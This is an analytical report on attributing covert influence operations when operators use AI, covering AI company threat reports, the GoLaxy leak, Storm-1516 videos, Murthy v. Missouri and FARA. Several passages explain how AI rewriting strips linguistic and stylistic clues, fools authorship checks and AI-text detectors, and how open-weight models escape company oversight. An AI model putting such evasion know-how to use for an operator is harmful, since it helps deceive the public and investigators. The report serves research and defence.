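Clumsy language used to be the easiest clue to foreign origin for ordinary readers to spot. People writing in a second language tend to carry over habits from their first, such as dropping "the" or translating idioms word for word, and specialists can sometimes identify the first language from these traces.

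The International Burke Institute, the fake Israeli think tank that Russian operators promoted, left some of these traces and hid others. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English and told it to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. But OpenAI's models did not write the institute's website, where an article called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". An English or German speaker would be very unlikely to use that word, so OpenAI concluded that software had probably translated the article from a Slavic language.

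Experiments suggest that unassisted writing contains a great deal of evidence of the writer's origin, which could be lost when AI generates the text. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Salle gave GPT-4 English exam essays by native speakers of eleven languages and asked it to name each writer's first language. It was right 91.7 percent of the time without being trained for the task, compared with about 9 percent for guessing. AI has therefore made this evidence easier to detect.

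AI editing can remove much of what makes a writer sound foreign. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran 91 English exam essays from a Chinese education forum through seven AI-text detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61 percent of the essays as machine-written, largely because the vocabulary was limited. After ChatGPT enriched the word choice to sound more like a native speaker's, the figure fell to about 12 percent. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not test whether the writers' first language could still be identified after the editing.

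Personal style is harder to remove completely. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) tested whether software could still recognise who wrote film reviews after ChatGPT had paraphrased them. The software's score fell by 46 percent if it had learned from the original reviews, but by only 26 percent if it had learned from paraphrased ones. An investigator who has seen AI-rewritten samples of an author's work can therefore recover part of the stylistic evidence.

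AI rewriting can also make a text look like someone else's work. In *Masks and Mimicry* (2025), Alperin, Leekha and colleagues used AI to fool a program that judges whether two texts have the same author. Their best method for hiding an author succeeded 92 percent of the time, and their best method for imitating a different author 78 percent. So a resemblance to a known operator's writing is now weaker evidence of who wrote a text. None of these four experiments used real propaganda. Three used models from 2023, so current models may remove more of the evidence of origin.

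Duplicated text is useful for a different reason: it shows that accounts work together. An operator with too few writers has to reuse material, and a search for one unusual sentence can expose the whole network. A language model can write a different comment for each account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group linked to Rybar, a Russian network, that generated short comments in batches. Accounts on X and Telegram that seemed to come from different parts of the world then posted them.

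Many operators still copy text, however. A network that Meta traced to Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write original articles for its fake news sites, but one group of its accounts posted identical messages within moments of each other. Of 36 Burke Institute articles that OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, and some carried the wrong author's name.

AI-made profile photos make fake accounts harder to find. An investigator can often find the original of a stolen photo by searching for the image, but an AI-made face has no original. One Iranian network also gave the same invented person several matching pictures. AI-made photos do less harm to attribution, because a stolen photo proves that a profile is false without showing who stole it.

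Working hours also become a weaker clue, because software can post at any time of day. A commercial operation in Israel connected its fake accounts to an AI company's service, which wrote comments suited to each post. Clusters of automated accounts promoted a few main ones, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". But most operations still need people. One Chinese user asked ChatGPT to edit reports that described an effort with hundreds of staff.

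### A domestic network with the same tools

Signs of AI use do not establish foreign origin, because domestic operators use AI too, as Meta's two reports of 2026 show. The March report describes a network that targeted Pakistanis with praise for the central government and messages of national unity. Meta attributed the network to Inter-Services Public Relations, the Pakistani military's public relations wing.

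The accounts posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province where separatists have long fought the state. The operators used AI to research possible targets, write fluent posts in English and Urdu, build a website called The Balochistan Diaries and create lifelike video "journalists" who appeared in interviews. They also stole photographs of people in regional dress. Meta removed 23 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages and 14 Instagram accounts. About 64,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages.

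The table compares this network with three foreign ones from the same two reports. Its last column lists only the evidence of origin that Meta or OpenAI has published.

| Network | Audience | Made with AI | Published evidence of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani military's public relations wing | Pakistan | Posts, a website, video journalists | About $3,000 of advertising, paid mostly in rupees |
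| Iranian network removed in late 2025 | Mainly the United States | Profile pictures of invented people | Unspecified signals linking it to people in Iran; no advertising |
| Burke Institute | Western countries, chiefly France | Profile pictures, video, posts | Prompts in Russian, Slavic wording; advertising in three currencies |
| Israeli commercial operation | Eight countries, including France and the United States | Automated comments | Unspecified links to people in Israel; about $100 of advertising |

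The "Made with AI" column does not distinguish the domestic network from the foreign ones. The payments help more, but rupees alone prove little, because an operator may choose a currency to blend in. Meta suspected that a Chinese network posing as Taiwanese did this when it bought advertisements in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars. AI leaves payment evidence intact, but two of the four networks in the table spent almost nothing on advertising and so produced little of it.

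Meta has not published the evidence that connected the Pakistani network to the military. Its investigation began with information from another company.

The Iranian network shows how easily the same operators can move between foreign and domestic work. After Meta removed the network, they tried to return with two groups of accounts. One group posed as Americans and stayed mostly silent, probably held in reserve. The other joined conversations about protests and government crackdowns inside Iran. An American agency might have treated the first group as foreign and the second as outside its mandate, although the same people ran both.

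Meta says it found all the networks in its August report through their behaviour, their technical traces and the connections between accounts, which operators find hard to hide completely even with AI. This is good evidence that these methods still work, but Meta can count only the networks it caught. It also warns that its advantage may not last, because AI agents can now plan and carry out many steps on their own, though it had not yet seen operators use them widely.

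### A worked example

A short calculation shows how much one weakened clue can matter. Suppose an investigator finds a network of fake accounts and, before examining it, puts the odds that it is foreign at 1 to 2, a probability of about 33 percent. That is roughly the share of networks that Meta, in its 2022 figures, found to be aimed solely abroad. The investigator then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the network is foreign than if it is domestic.

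| Evidence | Calculation | Odds of foreign to domestic | Probability that the network is foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |
| Odd phrasing, before AI | 0.5 × 6 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Odd phrasing, after AI | 0.5 × 1.2 | 0.6 to 1 | 37.5% |
| Odd phrasing after AI, plus technical evidence | 0.6 × 10 | 6 to 1 | 86% |

AI can weaken evidence of origin by removing clues that foreign networks produce more often than domestic ones. In an invented example, 60 percent of foreign networks and 10 percent of domestic ones produce odd phrasing, so the ratio is 6. If AI corrects most of the foreign networks' mistakes, so that only 12 percent still produce it, and the domestic share stays the same, the ratio falls to 1.2. The same phrasing is then almost useless as evidence of origin. Strong technical evidence, such as a server that a known foreign operation has used, can make up for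 the loss.

AI also changes what the investigator should infer from good writing. Under the old figures, 40 percent of foreign networks and 90 percent of domestic ones wrote without odd phrasing, so good writing would lower the probability of foreign origin from 33 to 18 percent. Under the new figures, it hardly changes that probability. An investigator who still relies on the old figures will wrongly clear many foreign networks because their English is good.

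AI makes very specific slips, such as "Svetofor coalition", rarer but not much less informative. Such a slip can keep a high ratio because hardly any domestic operator would make it. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent, so two clues that the same operator planted to implicate Russia, for example, should not count twice. If the operators' precautions reduced the technical ratio from 10 to 3, the final probability would be 64 percent instead of 86.

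### Detecting AI does not identify the user

Investigators have three main ways to check whether AI made a piece of content:

- A watermark is a hidden pattern that a company's model adds to its output and that the company's software can recognise later.
- A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that lists the tools used to make or edit it.
- A classifier is software that estimates from statistical features whether a machine produced the content.

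If the imaginary video of burning ballots carried Google's watermark, this would show that Google's software had made it, but Google has users in most countries. The foreign contractor, an American party volunteer or a student could have made the video. A provenance record might also list the application and the time, but it usually doesn't name a person, and platforms often remove the record when they process an upload.

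A classifier gives even less information, because it may not identify the tool. The detectors that Liang and colleagues tested also wrongly flagged many people writing in a second language, so an agency that treated machine-written text as a sign of foreign propaganda could suspect immigrants who had written every word themselves.

Detecting AI-generated content can still show the public that a filmed event never happened, which is why labelling laws can rely on it, and it may show an investigator which company to ask for records.

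Some traces in AI-made content are more specific. The same generated face or visual flaw on several websites may connect them, much as Viginum used images made with Gemini to connect the sites that attacked La France Insoumise. But everyone who uses a popular model may get similar flaws, so a shared flaw is weak evidence of a connection unless it is rare.

Operators also sometimes publish a model's notes by mistake. In *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), the security company Recorded Future describes fake news sites tied to John Mark Dougan, an American who took refuge in Russia. Some articles included the model's note that they were written in a cynical tone towards the US government and presented Republicans and Russia favourably. Such a note is strong evidence of what the operator wanted, but a domestic activist could have given the same instruction.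 Recorded Future relied on other evidence to connect the sites to Russia, including technical links to an earlier site that Dougan ran.

### What an AI company can see

An AI company sees both operators' requests and the results, so it can search social media for text or images its model generated and find the accounts that published them. OpenAI uncovered the whole Burke Institute operation this way, starting from an investigation of some AI-written posts.

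The language of the prompts is often a clue to their origin. One group of accounts, which OpenAI judged likely to be Chinese, wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm but prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, instead of the Traditional characters usual in Hong Kong. They worked mostly during mainland business hours. In the Burke Institute case, one operator repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of posts from Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States and other countries.

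Operators also use the model for office work, including documents they would not knowingly post on Facebook. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes likely Chinese accounts that generated cartoons and comments against American technology policy and had ChatGPT edit their work reports. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), such reports revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection.

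In one case, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had it polish status reports on "cyber special operations", which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described forged documents, false complaints to get dissidents' accounts closed and the impersonation of American officials.

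This comes much closer to identifying a principal than a server address does. But the reports are one official's account of work that the official had reason to exaggerate to superiors. OpenAI could check them only in part, by finding online activity that matched some of the tactics they described.

The language of a request doesn't establish the user's country or employer, since many people in Israel, Latvia and the United States speak Russian. OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the Burke Institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. Investigators at an AI company may examine the activity of customers at home and abroad, whereas an American intelligence agency would generally need a court order before targeting a citizen's conversations.

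One company's records may also cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian campaign, apparently run by a marketing company, that tried to make videos with AI tools from companies other than OpenAI. Companies can see more of an operation by sharing leads. After Meta found a Russian network aimed at Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, it passed the information to OpenAI, which identified the same operators among its own users and removed them.

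### Models that anyone can download

Sharing leads does not help if no company has any records. Users can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers without an account with the developer. The developer never sees their requests, so it cannot ban them or tell an investigator who made a particular video.

Chinese operators are already using such models. The status reports described plans for a large influence operation partly powered by Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). CyberScoop notes that the reports mentioned the Chinese model DeepSeek running on the operators' own systems. OpenAI learned this only because someone involved still used ChatGPT to edit the reports.

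*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) found that operators linked to Russia depend on AI tools available on the open market, whereas those linked to China can also use advanced Chinese ones. American AI companies may therefore be better placed to notice Russian operations than Chinese ones. This difference will probably shrink as Russian operators also download models to run themselves. The Moscow centre that the US Treasury sanctioned in 2024 had already set up its own server for its AI tools.

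Running a model privately still leaves some evidence, because the computing has to happen somewhere. If the operator rents a server, investigators can look into the hosting company's customer and payment records. If the operator owns the hardware, they may need an informant, an intercepted message or a leak.

### The GoLaxy documents

A disgruntled employee apparently leaked 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that sells AI-assisted propaganda. They are the most detailed public evidence about such a company. In April 2025 a colleague sent a link to the documents to Brett Goldstein, a national security researcher at Vanderbilt University, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson later published them in an online archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

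The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that tracks political debate, selects people to target and is meant to produce replies quickly. In one example, GoLaxy narrowed 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong to about 3,000 key figures, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The company also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. Former American officials found no evidence that the company had run an operation in the United States.

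Researchers disagree about how much of this GoLaxy had done. In a guest essay that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted (2025), the Vanderbilt researchers wrote that the company was already running the new kind of operation. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) is more cautious. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and they do not establish whether GoLaxy used the system to generate and spread propaganda automatically.

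The dates also cast doubt on one widely repeated claim. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy created personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and allegedly used the personas before Taiwan's January 2024 election and against opponents of Hong Kong's 2020 security law. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, so neither campaign can have used it. GoLaxy may have used older software or human writers, and its sales documents may claim things it only hoped to do.

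Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, reports that the fake accounts identified in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns. She also describes a large, competitive Chinese industry of similar firms, most of whose systems still depend on human operators. These firms have struggled to find enough staff with good foreign language skills, a shortage she expects generative AI to ease. If it does, poor language will no longer help foreign readers recognise Chinese propaganda.

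Evidence about GoLaxy's connection to the Chinese state does not depend on anything the company posted. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, founded GoLaxy, which claims in its documents to have worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. Former American officials said that US intelligence had confirmed such work. GoLaxy denied any government affiliation or work on elections. But after reporters contacted the company, it began removing references to its national security work from its website.

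GoLaxy's business was domestic at first, and by 2009 it was selling Chinese officials and companies a system for spotting public anger online. Ohlberg finds that even authorities in small Chinese cities now want such services to cover Western platforms, partly because Chinese citizens and emigrants use them. An American analyst who traced fake accounts on X to one of these firms would have good evidence that the accounts were Chinese. But if their purpose was to answer complaints from a Chinese city's own residents, they would not meet the American definition of foreign malign influence, which requires an attempt to influence the United States.

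## Foreign material spread by domestic accounts

Domestic amplifiers, the residents who share a foreign operator's convincing video unprompted, can supply much of its audience. Their reposts are their own protected speech, so an agency with a foreign-only mandate can expose or punish the source and still have no power over the copies that people see.

### A fake voter in Georgia

On 31 October 2024, five days before the presidential election, a 20-second video began to circulate on X. In it, a man who said he was a Haitian immigrant showed several Georgia identity cards and talked about voting more than once for Kamala Harris, in two counties. The Associated Press checked two of the cards and found no matching voter in either county, according to ABC News' *US officials say video falsely depicting voter fraud in Georgia*.

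That night Brad Raffensperger, the Republican secretary of state who runs Georgia's elections, called the video false and "likely foreign interference" in his *Statement from Secretary Raffensperger* (2024). He wrote that CISA was investigating, and he asked Elon Musk, who owns X, and the heads of other platforms to take the video down. He could do all this without being sure where the video came from, because he already knew it was fake and his office's powers don't depend on whether content is foreign or domestic.

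The next day, ODNI, the FBI and CISA announced that "Russian influence actors" had manufactured the video (ODNI 2024). They relied on unspecified intelligence and on similar videos that Russian operators had made before, which helps explain how they identified a source so quickly.

The Georgia announcement covered only the people who made the video. A week earlier, ODNI and its partners had announced that Russian actors "manufactured and amplified" the Bucks County ballot video, but for Georgia they wrote only "manufactured". They did not explain the difference, but it fits CNN's reporting on the first post of the Georgia video. Rosales and Murphy report in *A pro-Trump influencer says a Russian agent paid him $100* that the post came from a Massachusetts man with more than 650,000 followers on X. He told them that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin propagandist in Sydney, had paid him to post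 it.

Because the Massachusetts man was paid, he was not a domestic amplifier, but users who shared his post unprompted were. According to PolitiFact, the video also circulated in X's "Election Integrity Community", a forum for reports of suspected fraud. The man deleted his post the following day, after it had received more than half a million views. CNN also reports 2.6 million views for a post he deleted after talking to its reporters, but does not make clear how the two figures are related. Other users kept sharing versions of the video after he deleted his.

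| Who acted | What federal agencies could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| The Russian makers | Name them, impose sanctions, bring charges | Arrest them in Russia |
| Boikov, in Sydney | Investigate the payments, impose sanctions | Arrest him without Australia's help |
| The paid American | Investigate whether he acted for a foreign principal | Order him to delete the post |
| Americans who shared it unpaid | Tell the public that the video was fake and Russian | Investigate or punish them merely for sharing it |

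Two rules protect the people in the last row. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected speech. Exceptions include fraud and defamation, but passing on a false story about immigrants voting is usually neither. The Privacy Act of 1974 also generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or authorised law enforcement work justifies it. An official who listed people who had shared the Georgia video could have broken that law.

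### How Storm-1516 reaches real users

Researchers connect the Georgia video to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that also made the Bucks County video. The most detailed official account of how its stories spread is a Viginum report that SGDSN, the service's parent body, published in May 2025. Viginum examined 77 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, of which 35 attacked Ukraine and at least 12 targeted the American election. They followed a rough sequence:

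1. A disposable account or a paid one posts the story, often with a staged or AI-altered video.
2. In some cases foreign news outlets, some of them probably paid, publish the story and make it look better sourced.
3. Pro-Russian accounts and other Russian operations repeat it.
4. If the operators are lucky, people outside the operation pick it up.

When the fake video about the Texas Senate candidate appeared in October 2026, 15 accounts that the Clemson researcher Darren Linvill identified as bots shared the first post immediately, according to NPR. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings put one of the videos in new posts, and other accounts began pasting those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. Even a federal warning issued within a day, as one was in 2024, would have come after the large accounts posted the video.

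A second video imitated a newscast to target Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, and used the name and picture of his former intern Haya Akbik. She told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". X took down the original posts of both videos, but copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). CISA did not answer the reporters' request for comment.

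The best recent figures on reach come from a campaign against Armenia's government before the June 2026 parliamentary election. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 15 Storm-1516 stories in detail and found 475 posts on X with a combined 149.5 million views. Of the 224 posts from accounts with an identifiable country, 118 came from the United States, 20 from the United Kingdom and only four from Russia. Nine posts in ten were in English.

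These figures do not establish that Americans did most of the spreading of the Kremlin's material. More than half of all the posts came from accounts with no identifiable country, and an operator can fake a location. DFRLab judged with moderate confidence that some accounts were taking money. The view counts are also doubtful, since Bloomberg found that Russian operators use bots to inflate views on other videos. The 15 stories drew about 176,000 likes, replies and other interactions, roughly one for every 850 views. Voluntary sharing by residents may well account for most of the real audience, but nobody has measured it.

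Whether a speaker counts as domestic depends on which government is asking. An American who sincerely repeats a false story about Armenia's prime minister is a domestic speaker to a US agency, but to an Armenian agency is a foreigner spreading falsehoods about an Armenian election.

Some people who spread foreign material have far more influence than an ordinary user. In November 2023 Storm-1516 spread a false report that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen military aid. JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, repeated the claim when explaining why he opposed further aid, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). A senator's argument about public spending is the most protected kind of political speech, wherever the claim came from.

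In February 2025, a fake video from Matryoshka, a separate Russian bot network, spread further. It carried the branding of E! News, an entertainment outlet, and claimed that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had paid Angelina Jolie, Ben Stiller and other actors millions of dollars to visit Ukraine. *False claims USAID paid celebs to visit Ukraine* (Atkinson, 2025) found no evidence of the payments, and Stiller wrote that he had paid for his own trip. Donald Trump Jr. and Elon Musk both shared the video. Musk was then running a White House cost-cutting office, and the administration had put most of USAID's staff on leave.

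The video drew more than 13 million views and a thread summarising it another 12 million, according to The Insider's *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk*, though the two totals probably count many people twice. Musk's involvement raises a problem that no test of origin can solve, because an agency that answers to the president may be reluctant to announce that one of the president's advisers has spread a Russian fake.

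### A rumour that began in Sweden

In Sweden, a story spread in the opposite direction. A Swedish law known by its initials, LVU, lets social services take a child into care without the parents' consent when the child's health or development is at serious risk. A campaign named after the law accused the authorities of kidnapping Muslim children.

The campaign began with Swedish protests in the summer of 2021, according to the Swedish Defence University's *LVU campaign highlights vulnerabilities in society* (2023). In AFP's *Sweden battles disinformation on 'kidnappings' of Muslim children*, the terrorism researcher Magnus Ranstorp said the main source was a Facebook group where parents said they had unfairly lost their children. Radical imams in Sweden and abroad took up the stories, as did Nyans, a small new Swedish party that campaigned on the issue before the 2022 election. Muslim influencers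 with millions of followers then joined in.

In December 2021 the story spread rapidly on Arabic-language Twitter and on YouTube through videos of crying parents and children, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Sweden DisinfoFactsheet* (2023). The new Psychological Defence Agency found that many of the videos were old and shown in a false context. Social workers received threats, and the Government of Sweden's *Government taking strong action against disinformation and rumour-spreading campaign* (2023) warned that children might go without support they were entitled to.

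Origin tests work badly here. If the test depends on where a claim began, the rumour stays Swedish even when a preacher abroad repeats it to millions. If it depends on who is speaking, the preacher's version is foreign and the parents' version is not, although both make the same accusation. Many of the foreign influencers posted openly to their own followers, so the French criteria would probably exclude them. The American definition of foreign malign influence, applied to Sweden, would exclude anyone without government backing.

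The Swedish agency's broader mandate let it study the whole campaign. It commissioned *LVU-kampanjen* (Ranstorp and Ahlerup, 2023) to trace the story in Sweden and abroad. Ranstorp and Ahlerup reviewed leading foreign accounts in Arabic and Turkish every day. They concluded that the Swedish and international sides could not be separated, because foreign actors were exploiting existing distrust of the authorities. A study limited to foreign accounts would have missed the months in which the grievance took shape.

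A drawback of this breadth is that the parents' protest became part of a government-commissioned study of disinformation, even though some of them had real complaints about real decisions. University researchers did the work, so officials did not have to read through citizens' posts themselves, but a state agency still chose the subject.

### Three Dutch outlets on an EU list

In early 2018 an EU project aimed only at foreign disinformation ended up accusing domestic media. The project, a website called EUvsDisinfo, is run by the East StratCom Task Force, which the EU set up in its diplomatic service in 2015 to challenge Russian disinformation. The site lists false or misleading pro-Kremlin claims and links to the outlets that published them.

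The list came to include articles from three Dutch outlets: the regional newspaper De Gelderlander, the blog GeenStijl and the comment site The Post Online. De Gelderlander's article was about the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, most of them Dutch. According to *Dutch Parliament Approves Motion Calling To Disband EUvsDisinfo* (Schenk, 2018), the articles quoted pro-Kremlin people and organisations or contained criticism of Ukraine. An outlet can do either without endorsing the people it quotes or working for Russia.

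The outlets sued and asked for €20,000 a day until the EU corrected the record, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch media outlets take EU to court over disinformation claims* (2018). On 8 March, six days before the hearing, EUvsDisinfo published a retraction, which is reproduced in Schenk's *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure* (2018). That week the Dutch parliament had passed a motion urging the government to press the EU to abolish the project. DutchNews.nl reported that Kajsa Ollongren, the interior minister, had supported EUvsDisinfo but backed down after the vote.

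EUvsDisinfo could not remove an article or fine anyone, but its label was a public accusation from the EU, which is a real penalty for a newspaper because its business depends on readers' trust. *The problems with EU measures against fake news* (Jurjens and van den Brink, 2018) describes the method as "naming and shaming". The three outlets were accused without a hearing, but they could afford lawyers, which many bloggers cannot.

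The Dutch parliament's motion, which held that no government body at any level should label publications as fake news, went further than the mistake required. The simpler remedy is for officials to rebut the claim and name its source without listing everyone who repeated it. The French foreign ministry did something similar in February 2026, when a bogus website published a fake story linking President Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. NewsGuard counted 38,000 posts on X spreading the claim, with 20.4 million views. The ministry answered the story from its own X account and did not need to work out which posts came from French citizens.

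### *Murthy v. Missouri* and the settlements that followed

Officials who contact a platform about a resident's post may be able to get it removed, which goes beyond expressing an opinion. Missouri, Louisiana and five individual users sued the federal government over such contacts in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). They argued that officials had pressured companies into restricting Americans' posts, mostly about COVID-19 and elections.

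The July 2023 order made an exception for warnings about foreign attempts to influence elections, but the government still stopped sending tips to Meta after it. The appeals court judges pointed to a possible reason for caution when they noted that the FBI had not limited its work to foreign threats, since its election command posts had also flagged domestic posts with the wrong voting hours. An official who cannot tell whether an account is foreign cannot be sure that the exception applies.

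In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the suit. Justice Barrett wrote that they had to show that a particular agency's pressure on a particular platform had led to a restriction on their own posts, and that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had often acted on their own judgement.

The plaintiffs also argued that the removals had injured them as listeners, the interest the Court had protected in *Lamont*. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad", because it would let any user sue over the removal of anyone else's posts. To sue, a listener now needs a concrete connection to the speaker. An American who wants to read a foreign post that a platform removed under government pressure may therefore have a right to receive it but no way to enforce that right in court.

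The Court did not decide when a request to a platform becomes coercion. Four weeks earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a case about insurers, it had confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not threaten them. In *Murthy*, the justices did not apply that rule to social media or decide whether officials have more freedom to flag a resident's post if it copies foreign propaganda. Justice Alito's dissent, which two colleagues joined, called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional", and the Louisiana Attorney General quoted those words when announcing the settlement.

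That settlement came in March 2026, when the Justice Department agreed to a consent decree, a court order that prohibits the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from coercing social media companies to remove content, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The order does not name the FBI. It lasts ten years and protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the two states' official ones, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. In May the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in a related suit by Alex Berenson, a writer and critic of COVID-19 vaccines whom Twitter had banned in 2021.

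According to Particle News' summary, the three agencies may still share information with platforms and call a post wrong, as long as they make no threats. On that reading, the decree would not stop CISA from joining another statement like the one about the Georgia video. Because the government settled, no court has answered the questions that *Murthy* left open.

### Does amplification make the line meaningless?

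These cases support a serious objection to origin tests. If residents provide much of the reach, an agency that can act only against the foreign source addresses a small part of the problem. The content may not be distinctively foreign either. Linvill told NPR that Storm-1516 builds on stories already circulating among Americans, because it is easier to reinforce a belief than to change one. A Russian fake about immigrants voting illegally and an American's sincere but mistaken post on the subject may differ only in who made them. In Sweden, the story passed back and forth until that difference disappeared too.

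Defenders of the line can answer that its purpose was to limit what a government may do to its own people, not to keep foreign ideas out. Corliss Lamont was entitled to read the *Peking Review*, and he would have been equally entitled to repeat its arguments in his pamphlets. On this view, the rule is working as intended when the agencies have no power over Americans who shared the Georgia video, however many there were. If people lost the right to speak whenever a foreign government liked their message, any government could easily abuse this by finding a foreigner who agreed with its critics.

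The reply is right about the limits on power but less satisfying about choice. Lamont knew whose magazine he was reading, but people who shared the Georgia video thought they were watching a Haitian voter, so they could not have knowingly adopted a message from the Russian government. This is a reason to tell people the source, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Meese v. Keene*, and to do it quickly. People who still share the video after learning its source are speaking for themselves.

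Disclosures also have to name only the foreign source, not the domestic accounts that share its material. The American agencies did this in 2024 when they named the makers of the Georgia video but not the people who shared it, whereas EUvsDisinfo also listed newspapers. Officials are more tempted to go further when they judge a foreign operation by its total reach, because most of the views they are trying to reduce may then come from posts by their own citizens.

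## Foreign direction through hired firms, fronts and unwitting locals

An American can legally share Russian propaganda unprompted, but may be breaking the law by posting it on the Russian government's instructions. A foreign principal therefore has a reason to make the people it hires look like volunteers, and sometimes to keep them from learning whom they work for. The practice is older than generative AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, from 2018, describes Russians who recruited and paid Americans to stage political rallies. According to the indictment, the Americans did not know they were dealing with Russians.

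### Money, instructions, content and publisher

A principal using a proxy to reach an audience may send money, give instructions, shape the content and find a credible person or outlet to publish it. An investigator who uncovers one of these links can often follow it to the others, so a careful principal disguises them all.

Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that published videos by right-wing commentators, is the best documented example. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly funding and directing the company. The details come mainly from the indictment, *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), and remain allegations because both defendants were at large.

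RT hid the money by sending it through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* puts the total at about $9.7 million in less than a year, which was nearly 90 percent of Tenet's bank deposits. The note on one $318,800 transfer described it as payment for iPhones.

The two RT employees gave instructions under false identities. Kalashnikov posed as an outside editor, and Afanasyeva posted and assigned videos under the names "Helena Shudra" and "Victoria Pesti". After gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Afanasyeva asked one of Tenet's founders to focus on "the Ukraine/U.S. angle", although the Islamic State had claimed responsibility.

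The videos showed little sign of foreign direction. Tenet posted nearly 2,000 of them, many about immigration, inflation and other issues Americans argue over, and the commentators did not all agree. RT, according to prosecutors, wanted to widen existing divisions, and sincere Americans could do that in their own words.

To recruit commentators with large followings, Tenet had to explain where the money came from. It named "Eduard Grigoriann", a wealthy banker who did not exist. When one commentator asked about him, a founder passed on a one-page profile. emptywheel's *Don Jr's Online Buddies Allegedly Demand $5 Million from Russian Shell Companies* quotes the indictment on a mistake by the person posing as Grigoriann, who announced himself for an appointment at 3:58 p.m. Paris time, when it was 4:58 p.m. in Moscow. Two minutes later he searched Google for "time in Paris" and apologised for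 getting the hour wrong.

The business terms were also suspicious. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* reports that one commentator's contract paid $400,000 a month and another's $100,000 per weekly video. The founder had warned "Grigoriann's" representatives that it would be hard to cover such fees with advertising, but they went ahead anyway. By the time of the indictment, RT had spent roughly 60 cents for each of Tenet's 16 million YouTube views. Such terms are a reason to ask questions, but they do not prove that a government is paying, because rich people also fund unprofitable media for their own political reasons.

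### What makes someone an agent

Two American laws apply to proxies like these. FARA, the 1938 registration law, covers people who act in the United States at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal and do certain kinds of work for it, such as political activity, publicity or handing out money. The principal can be a foreign government, a political party, a company or a private person abroad.

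FARA can still apply when a foreign principal uses a shell company, because it also covers people who take orders or requests from an intermediary that the principal directs, or finances "in whole or in major part". Tenet, which got almost nine-tenths of its deposits from RT, would fit that description.

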